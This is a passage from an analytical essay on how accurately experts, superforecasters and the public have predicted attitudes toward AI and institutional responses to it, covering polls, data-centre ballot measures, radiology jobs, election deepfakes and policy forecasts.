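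Attitudes toward AI have moved more than its salience did in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The share who expect AI to reduce US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

Simple extrapolation would have poorly predicted the share of Americans who said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good. The share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, or about 4.5 points a year. Continuing that trend gives 26.5% for 2026, which is 12.5 points below the actual figure of 39%. A forecast of no change from 2025 would have been 8 points too low. An expert who expected attitudes to get somewhat worse would have been more accurate than either forecast.

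With only three past observations, extending the trend can give quite different forecasts for adults under 30, depending on where the line starts. The share who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. A line through 2024 and 2025 gives a 2026 forecast of 45%, very close to the actual figure, while a line from 2023 gives only 39%.

Forecasters of public attitudes also have to specify which poll they are predicting. The three results below, from late 2025 and 2026, all measure whether Americans are positive or negative about AI.

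| Poll | Comparison | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|
| David Shor | Optimistic or pessimistic about AI | +4 points |
| YouGov | Benefits or drawbacks outweigh | −11 points |
| Bentley-Gallup | More good or more harm | −30 points |

Opinion probably didn't swing by 34 points between these polls. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 52% of people chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and only 9% said it does more good. In Shor's poll, 24% were unsure. A forecast that "the public will turn against AI" could be right according to one of these polls and wrong according to another taken the same month.

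AI Digest's survey for 2026 avoids this problem by naming the poll. Respondents forecast the share of Americans who will tell YouGov that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who will say the opposite. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is a prediction market on the same question. In April 2026 its traders gave rounded probabilities of 34% for a result below −20 points, 27% for −20 to −10, and 40% for anything higher. This implies a median of roughly −14, slightly below the latest result of −11. Cotra's forecast for the Shor poll was +4, the same as that poll's latest result.

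These forecasters expect attitudes to stay near their latest value but salience to grow several times over. The attitude question is still open, and the organisers will declare it ambiguous if YouGov publishes no comparable poll in the second half of 2026.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in 41 local contests on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

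The morning after the election, *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) quoted a New York politician who said AI had made its "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics. But a week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his post-election poll, with only 1% of voters saying it drove their vote.

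Both accounts can be largely right about what they measured. The vote shows which side people take when asked, while salience shows whether they would have raised the subject themselves. Someone choosing a governor has to weigh prices, schools, abortion and other issues together, and AI may come last, but someone voting on a local measure has to answer only a question about data centres. Consistent with this, when Buchanan asked voters in his own poll which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

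Voters may also have described the same worry differently. They complained about electricity bills and water use, and someone who voted against a data centre to keep bills down could truthfully tell a pollster that they voted on the cost of living. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". It is hard to tell how much they were reacting to AI and how much to a large, noisy building that employs few people. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that the practical objections were reasonable and that wider anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings.

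The 40 victories are weaker evidence of national opinion than they look. The contests took place in only ten states, and presumably in communities where somebody already objected to a data centre or expected objections. They also took place on the same day, amid the same national news, so they count as far fewer than 41 independent tests of opinion. But Persily observed that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike, which suggests that opposition wasn't confined to one party's supporters.

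General warnings that AI would provoke a backlash are too vague to score against these votes. One panellist was more specific in 2025, when Murphy and colleagues asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about obstacles to AI. The panellist thought it possible that AI would face more problems such as "it becoming impossible to build new data centers" in large parts of the country. The panellist identified the right target a year ahead but gave no probability or date, so nobody can score this forecast either.

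The panel's experts forecast what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that various obstacles had significantly slowed AI adoption compared with popular expectations in 2025. Their median forecasts were 30–35% for cultural resistance and 20–25% for a backlash against AI's effects on thinking, mental health and the environment. Their forecasts were higher for unreliable systems and the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's work, at 40% each.

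These forecasts are of little use for predicting local votes, because people can use AI every day and still oppose a data centre near their home. They will also be awkward to score, because the panel itself will decide which obstacles mattered, so the experts are predicting the panel's later judgement.

An accurate forecast of AI's salience could have badly misled a company planning where to build. If the company had known in advance that only 1% of voters would name AI as their main reason, it might reasonably have expected little trouble. But an issue with low salience can still have large consequences. Texas elected a governor who had campaigned on a moratorium on new data centres, though Curi describes the cost of living as the deciding issue for many people.

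### AI at work

LEAP collects forecasts of how people will use AI and what they will think of it. The table gives median forecasts from its first three surveys, conducted in 2025.

| Forecast for the United States | Latest known value | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 2%, later revised to 4.1% | 18% | 10% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
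| Adults using AI for companionship every day, 2040 | 6% | 30% | 20% |

Published figures for the first row conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says in its highlights that experts expect AI to assist 80% of work hours by 2030, but later gives 18% for both 2027 and 2030. The panel's own report gives 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, so the 80% is almost certainly a mistake.

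The experts disagreed considerably. A quarter of them gave a median forecast of 9% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Those with high forecasts pointed out that AI now comes built into ordinary email and office software, and that firms fear falling behind competitors. Those with low forecasts cited slow organisations and jobs such as plumbing and bartending.

The forecast for 2025 was probably too low, mainly because the panel started from a poor estimate. Murphy and colleagues told forecasters that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in September 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised their work, and the new midpoint for November 2024 was 4.1%. The median expert expected use to double by the end of 2025, but it had apparently reached that level a year earlier. According to the FRED Blog, the series has trended steadily upward since then.

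The revised figure makes the 2030 forecast hard to interpret. If the experts were thinking in multiples, 18% meant nine times the level before the revision, and they would have said about 37% had they seen the revised figure. If they were picturing how an office would work in 2030, they might still say 18%. The AI Digest forecasters had the same problem with revenue, and in both surveys, checking the latest figure before multiplying it would have removed part of the error.

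Another difficulty is that "use at work" can mean several things. By mid-2026 nearly four in ten employed adults said they had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to a tracker by Poleg, but it assists a much smaller share of work hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it.

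Even the share of work hours assisted by AI could mislead. One LEAP forecaster asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. If it counts as 30 minutes of assisted work, the share could level off or fall while AI's effect on the job kept growing, and a forecaster who correctly predicted that effect might still lose points.

### AI companions and self-driving cars

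A July 2025 poll found that 6% of American adults used AI for companionship at least once a day. The median LEAP expert expects this share to reach 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. These forecasts can't be checked yet because none of the dates has arrived.

The median forecasts lie almost exactly on a straight line, rising by 1.6 points a year to 2027, 1.7 points a year to 2030 and 1.5 points a year after that. The median can rise gradually even if few individual experts expect a gradual rise. For example, some may think that AI companions will spread as fast as social media, while others think that the novelty will wear off.

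Much of the disagreement was about which earlier behaviour to compare AI companions with. One forecaster used Facebook, which about half of American adults visited daily in 2021. Another used therapy, which they thought about a quarter of adults attended, and treated that share as an upper limit. Both used a base rate, as Good Judgment Project training recommended, but their forecasts differed widely because no past behaviour is clearly the right comparison.

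Poll results will also depend on how the questions are worded. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, from Elon University, found that 27% of adult internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI. This doesn't mean that daily companionship has already passed the forecast for 2030, because the 27% could include people who ask a chatbot for advice after an argument twice a year and never think of it as company.

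Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on most questions, but self-driving cars were one of the clearer exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reports that the median superforecaster expected them to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 20% for experts and 12% for the public. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, so their past records give little reason to prefer either group's forecast.

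LEAP's forecasters were much more willing to assume no change in happiness. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups' median forecasts put average life satisfaction at only about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. Many forecasters noted that life satisfaction had hardly changed during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the scientists who forecast life satisfaction in spring 2020 wrongly expected it to fall, so this caution seems sensible. However, a forecast that is the same in every scenario would not help identify a technology that did make people miserable.

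### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts generally expect much more benefit from AI than the public does. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The gap was nearly as large for the economy, at 69% and 21%. Few people in either group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections.

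The size of the overall gap varies between surveys.

| Survey | Experts positive about AI's long-term effect | Public positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 56% | 17% |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 57.5% | 42% |
| *Do as I Say*, 2026 | 33% | 10% |

The last row comes from *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed people who work on AI and language technology. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of LEAP's members of the public had taken part in earlier research, and they were especially engaged. This may explain why they were more positive than people in the other surveys, even after the institute weighted their responses to match the population.

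This gap could easily lead to bad forecasts if experts assume that the public will come to share their views. Someone who thinks AI will improve most jobs may expect workers to support it once they have tried it, and so underestimate opposition. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may expect the public to become alarmed as soon as it learns what the experts know. The forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey mostly belonged to this worried group, and they did overestimate how many people would call technology the top problem.

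But the evidence for this is thin. The staff of the AI Futures Project are among the people most publicly worried about AI, and the three who shared their results did better than most on salience. The Pew and LEAP questions asked experts what AI would do, and an expert who expects AI to be good for jobs can still correctly predict that most people will disagree.

A direct test would be to ask experts to forecast the public's answers to a named poll, have them answer the same questions themselves, and check whether their forecasts err towards their own opinions. AI Digest already has some of this data, since its forecasters gave both an estimate of the risk from AI and a forecast of salience. If the most worried forecasters also forecast the highest salience, that would support the explanation.

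Experts and the public also differ in how much AI use they expect. Across LEAP's forecasts of AI progress and use, the public expected less than the experts 71% of the time. Here the public could be the group projecting its own preferences onto others. People who don't want an AI companion may find it hard to imagine that 30% of adults will talk to one every day. If FRED Blog is right that the share of work hours assisted by AI has kept rising from about 4%, the public's forecast of 10% by 2030 leaves less room for growth than people thought when they made it.

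A forecast can be wrong about people's attitudes to AI and still be right about how much they use it, because people often use things they disapprove of. Gallup notes that young adults have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it. An adviser would have been wrong to infer from the polls that they would stop using it, or from their use that they had come to approve of it.

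## Forecasts of how institutions would respond to AI

There is much less evidence on how well experts predict what employers, courts and governments will do about AI. The main evidence is one famous remark about radiologists, warnings about the 2024 elections, predictions by a group of investors who grade themselves, and a survey whose policy forecasts come due at the end of 2026. These cases are also not a representative sample, since people discuss the radiology forecast largely because it failed. They can show how a forecast went wrong, but not how often experts are right about institutions.

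### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would be better than radiologists at their work within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years are now up, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025 to $571,000. Hospitals also added training places, which rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

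Hinton gave no number of jobs, so nobody can calculate the size of his error. But a 2016 forecast of no change in the number of radiologists would have been off by only about 10%, and a hospital that relied on it would have planned far better than one that stopped training radiologists.

Hinton was at least partly right about the technology. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, an AI model released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. More than 700 radiology models had clearance from the US regulator, but only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

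In 2025 Hinton said that his remark had been only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI in future. This makes his forecast more defensible, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job. According to Mousa's figures, radiologists spend 36% of their working time reading images and the rest on things like talking to patients, teaching and administration.

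A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the share of radiologists' time spent reading images, $a$ the share of that reading time AI saves, and $D$ the number of scans compared with the starting year. If the other work grows in line with the scans, the number of radiologists needed, compared with the starting year, is

$$L = D(1 - sa)$$

If AI halves reading time and the number of scans rises by 25%, as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, then $L = 1.25 \times (1 - 0.36 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.03, and hospitals need slightly more radiologists than before. If AI did all the reading, they would still need 80% as many. Hinton's forecast was about $a$, but the advice also depended on $s$ and $D$, which a health economist would have been better placed to estimate.

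AI may even have increased $D$. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce, adding to demand from an ageing population and wider insurance coverage. Pool's method, which starts from what a technology makes cheap, is meant to find effects like this.

Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a cancer. A market report by the data firm MedScout, described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), finds that payment determines which AI tools spread widely. It also finds that hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to get through more scans rather than to replace radiologists.

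Experts on hospitals might well have made a better forecast, but the evidence for this would have to be forecasts they made in 2016. Their explanations from 2026 don't count, because they already know what happened.

Some hospital leaders think the forecast was just early. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on a large scale. If Katz is right, the main obstacle is regulation, and a change in the rules could quickly reduce the number of jobs. Long-range workforce plans could then fail badly. ACR's *An Ongoing Partnership* describes one projection in which the radiology workforce grows by 20.9% by 2055 if training places and attrition rates stay the same.

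A fall in demand for radiologists after 2026 would not make the advice right. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 finished by about 2022 and has worked through a shortage since. Few people seem to have followed the advice. Hospitals filled 97.6% of their 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, compared with 98.4% the year before, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

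### Other employers

Radiologists have protections that most workers lack, including a licence, a payment rule that requires their signature and a growing number of patients. Junior office workers have none of these, so the failure of Hinton's forecast is weak evidence about office jobs.

The early data on young workers are mixed. Karger and colleagues review a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. Other causes, such as weaker demand for the firms' products, may therefore explain part of the fall.

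Forecasts of unemployment over the next few years differ enough to test. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects unemployment of 5% at the start of 2030, and only 6% if AI progress is rapid. Amodei is an expert on the technology and the economists are experts on labour markets, so this usefully repeats the disagreement over radiology. However, Amodei said only that this could happen and gave no probability, so unemployment of 5% would not clearly prove him wrong.

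### The elections of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many experts warned that AI fakes would mislead voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It linked this risk to AI and to the number of countries about to vote. The ranking is hard to score because it includes no estimate of how many elections would be disrupted and no definition of disruption.

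The forecast about the technology soon came true. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won the primary. Less than three weeks after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices.

Studies after the elections found much less harm than the warnings had suggested. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that *WIRED* journalists had collected worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive voters. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate speeches or make obvious jokes. Most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics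 and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers found during major elections in 2024.

Both sources have limitations. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society slowly, and they studied only cases that journalists had noticed. Meta had an interest in reporting that its platforms were safe. But the two sources agree, and a fake that changed a national result would probably have attracted attention.

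The warnings may have been wrong because they left out several steps between making a fake and changing an election. Suppose a fake video reaches 10% of voters, 20% of those believe it, and 5% of the believers change their vote. The video then changes 0.1% of all votes, which matters only in an extremely close race. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but it has much less effect on how many voters see them, believe them or change their vote, since many voters have already made up their minds and will believe an old photograph with a false caption if it suits them.

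People who still take the warnings seriously have two good replies. First, researchers may have missed the harm. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of the American election, but attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such material affects voters. Fakes sent in private messages are especially hard to count. Second, the damage may come later, as people learn to doubt genuine recordings and politicians learn to dismiss them as fakes.

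The forecasts defended in these replies are weaker than the original ones. A slow loss of trust is possible, but most people wouldn't call it a disrupted election. Romania's election was disrupted in December 2024, when the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential vote. The main allegations concerned coordinated accounts and undeclared promotion on TikTok, which didn't require convincing fakes. A forecast of online manipulation in general would have been more accurate than a forecast of deepfakes.

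The warnings may also have helped prevent harm, since technology companies promised in February 2024 to detect and label deceptive AI content. But prevention is probably not the full explanation, because most of the fakes that got through had little visible effect.

### Investors' predictions about governments

The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

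The investors' own breakdown by topic, which covers predictions made up to 2024, gives 67% for policy and 38% for geopolitics, but there were only six policy predictions and four geopolitical ones. The categories also mix different kinds of prediction. One policy prediction was about how AI companies would change their use of data, and one geopolitical prediction was about a Chinese laboratory making a breakthrough.

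State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes about eleven predictions of what governments, regulators and international bodies would do.

| Year made | Prediction for the following year | Investors' grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A developed country blocks an American or Chinese takeover of a leading AI company | Miss |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss |
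| 2022 | An elected politician in the US, UK or EU backs regulating advanced AI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2023 | US or UK competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
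| 2024 | A foreign state's investment of over $10 billion in a US AI lab leads to a national security review | Partial |
| 2024 | The EU's early implementation of its AI Act is softer than expected | Partial |
| 2025 | President Trump orders a ban on state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial |
| 2025 | An AI-driven cyberattack leads to the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial |
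| 2025 | "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | Miss |

With half credit for partial hits, the investors scored 41% on these eleven predictions and 60% on the other 58. Choosing which predictions belong in the table takes judgement. The table leaves out the correct prediction that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, although regulators were investigating the deal. Including it would raise the score to 46%. The sample is too small to prove that governments are harder to predict than companies, but the investors think they are better at predicting the technology and its builders.

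One of the two hits was essentially a forecast of no change, that international commitments would remain voluntary. Of the other ten forecasts, which all predicted some new development, only the investigation of Microsoft's deal was a full hit. The investors say they choose unlikely events because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". That is a reasonable way to write an interesting list, but they give no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether one hit in ten is good or bad.

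Some of the grades are also generous. In 2024, the investors gave partial credit to the prediction of an investigation over the US election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." That same year, they graded a prediction about the cost of training a model as a miss, although they also suggested giving it another year. Grading both as misses would lower their score on governments to 36%.

The investors say they usually get the direction right and the timing wrong. Their best example is the 2018 prediction about chips, which had not come true in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. This is a fair defence of that prediction, but it does not excuse missed deadlines in general. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation had the same trouble with dates.

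The prediction about President Trump shows why a year is often too short for institutions to respond. In December 2025 he issued an order that relied on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding to counter state AI laws. The Supreme Court had not struck it down by the time of grading. A president can sign an order in a day, but a case usually takes years to reach the Supreme Court, so a one-year prediction that required both the order and a ruling against it was very unlikely to come fully true.

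In 2025 the investors also predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' elections. They gave themselves partial credit before those elections. The local ballots that November showed the opposition was real, but it is still arguable whether it decided any of the larger races.

### Controls on AI models in 2026

A list of predictions can have a good success rate and still leave out the most important events. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. None of the investors' ten predictions from 2025 was about government access to unreleased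 models or a model being taken off the market. A no-change forecast would also have missed these events.

Even a forecast that anticipated this episode would have been hard to score. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the United States would require licences for advanced AI models by the end of 2026. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face one in practice. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second. A question about whether the government would make a company withdraw a released model would have had a clear answer, but someone would have had to imagine that event to ask it.

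In several of these cases, institutions responded with powers or rules they already had. The Commerce Department used export controls, the Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 law, and Medicare's payment rule protected radiologists without a new law about AI. Someone watching only for new legislation would have missed all three. These examples are events that stood out in hindsight, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

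### AI 2027 and similar scenarios

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same researchers, found that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The researchers had predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. They judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace.

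This is a fairly good record on technology and business, but it is almost no evidence of how well they can predict institutions. The government barely appears in the passages they graded. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain assures the government that a new model will refuse to help terrorists. In their comments on that passage, they discuss whether real models have become better at hacking and biology, but not how the government reacted.

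Most of the scenario's predictions about governments are for 2026 and 2027, when the US government becomes steadily more involved with the leading company and China brings its AI research under central control. Someone who trusts those predictions because the ones for 2025 did well is assuming that skill at forecasting technology carries over to politics, which Hinton's experience gives us reason to doubt.

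FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind *AI 2027* before the scenario was published and concluded that AI systems would take longer to match the best human programmers than the models predicted. One of its three reasons was government intervention. The United States intervened in June 2026, but it kept Anthropic's models off the market for less than three weeks. FutureSearch seems to have been right that governments would act, though so far there is little sign that they have slowed progress much. A year after making its forecast, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

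Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay in the same style, made a clearer prediction, that the US government would start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks this prediction as open, since national security agencies are increasingly involved but no such project exists. It will be a good test if someone decides in advance what counts as a formal project, because two honest graders could easily disagree, as the early-access framework shows.

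Independent grading would help with the problem of forecasters grading their own predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* is by a writer with no connection to the people who wrote the scenario, and it gives the evidence for and against each prediction. But it can't supply the probabilities that the scenario left out.

### What economists expected governments to do

The forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues are easier to score because they are probabilities with a deadline. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated the chance that the United States would implement each of six policies for dealing with AI's economic effects, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. A panel of economists will judge what counts as similar.

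The policies were large. The retraining scheme would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for courses, and the basic income would pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month. The "Manhattan Project" would spend about 0.4% of national income each year on speeding up AI. The compute tax would charge those who use a lot of electricity for AI and send the money to consumers.

The table gives each group's median probability. The last row shows the average Brier score each group's medians would receive if none of the policies is in place by the deadline.

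| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 10% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 20% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 10% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| Universal basic income | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 15% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Compute tax | 6.6% | 9.5% | 1% | 15% |
| Job guarantee | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier score if none happens | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

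By early December 2026 the United States had apparently adopted none of them, so this is the likely result. The superforecasters would then be the most accurate group and the public the least accurate, but no group could beat a no-change forecast of 0%, which would get a perfect score of zero. The public's probabilities add up to 0.88, so it expected nearly one of these very large programmes to be adopted within about a year. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to only about 0.11.

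The superforecasters' advantage here may come entirely from knowing that Congress seldom passes large new programmes quickly. Many respondents evidently gave this fact too little weight. The advantage doesn't show that superforecasters would recognise the rare year in which Congress does pass such a programme.

The survey also asked which policies people wanted, which helps show whether their hopes influenced their forecasts. They may have done so for the job guarantee, which 57% of the public supported but only 14% of economists did. The public's median forecast of its chance was 10%, compared with 0.8% for economists. But support doesn't explain the difference in forecasts for retraining. About three-quarters of both the public and the superforecasters supported it, yet the public's median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 3.5%. Superforecasters seem to have been better at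 separating what they wanted from what they expected, though a proper test would compare individuals rather than group medians.

The experts in the survey may not be typical of their professions. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. They adjusted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited, which changed the results little, but no adjustment can fully correct for differences between people who agree to spend eight hours on a survey and people who don't.

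Most of the other answers can't be checked yet. The forecasts of unemployment and inflation for March 2026 can be, but they test knowledge of the economy rather than of institutions. The economists also estimated the effects of each policy. For instance, they estimated that a job guarantee would raise the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point by 2030, but nobody can check that estimate unless the government introduces a job guarantee.

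Many respondents wrote that rapid AI progress would make these policies more likely in the long run, and some thought a basic income would become inevitable. A government would most want forecasts of these long-run responses, but the survey collected probabilities only up to the end of 2026. Two economists who both gave basic income a 0.4% chance by then could disagree completely about what Congress would do if millions of people lost their jobs in 2032.

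## Methods that help and how to apply them to advanced AI

Researchers can't yet grade most forecasts of how society will respond to AI, but they have learned a lot about forecasting methods from narrower questions. Experiments are especially useful for this because they give clear results without a ten-year wait.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. Their instructions differed in only one paragraph, which might offer a bonus or compare them with other workers. The experts saw the results for three rates of pay, then forecast the average score in 15 other versions.

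The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of as few as five experts improved accuracy a great deal. Selecting experts by their credentials did not help. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts who had worked on the topic did no better than those who hadn't. The experts had wrongly expected their most cited colleagues to be the most accurate.

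Experts beat students and online workers at predicting the scores, but not at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness. The online workers' pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Many of the online workers misjudged the general level of effort, which makes predicted scores less accurate but doesn't change the order of the versions. A city that only wants to know which of several messages will best reassure robo-taxi passengers could therefore reasonably ask a crowd of residents.

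A ten-minute key-pressing task is very different from a technological shock. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covered a wider range of research. It examined 100 projects that collected 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and had results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast again predicted the results quite well, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, expertise in the field made no difference, and confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people were accurate across many studies, as Tetlock and Mellers would expect.

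Averaging forecasts can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many came back.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

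The economists expected money to make little difference, or to tempt a few people into keeping the wallet. People returned the fullest wallets most often, so the economists were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers and found that some ways of combining forecasts identify the better of two policies more often than chance, but they describe forecasters' performance on some tasks as weak to moderate.

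### Language models as forecasters

Language models now do well on the same kind of question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict the size of each effect from the plans that researchers had registered before their experiments. Vivalt used only results that came out after the models' training data ended, so that the answers would not be in that data.

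The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions. That is about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice where half of people choose yes. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of forecasting no effect, and 39% lower than that of forecasting the average effect from the other papers. The model's 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and few human experts in this field are that well calibrated.

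Vivalt notes that other researchers have used models to imitate survey respondents and predicted the results of survey experiments from the simulated answers. All this work is about the effect of one influence at a time. Behavioural scientists were also fairly good at predicting such effects in 2020, but that didn't make them good at forecasting a whole country's mood.

AI systems are also roughly level with the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that includes data series and questions from prediction platforms. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on social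 and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

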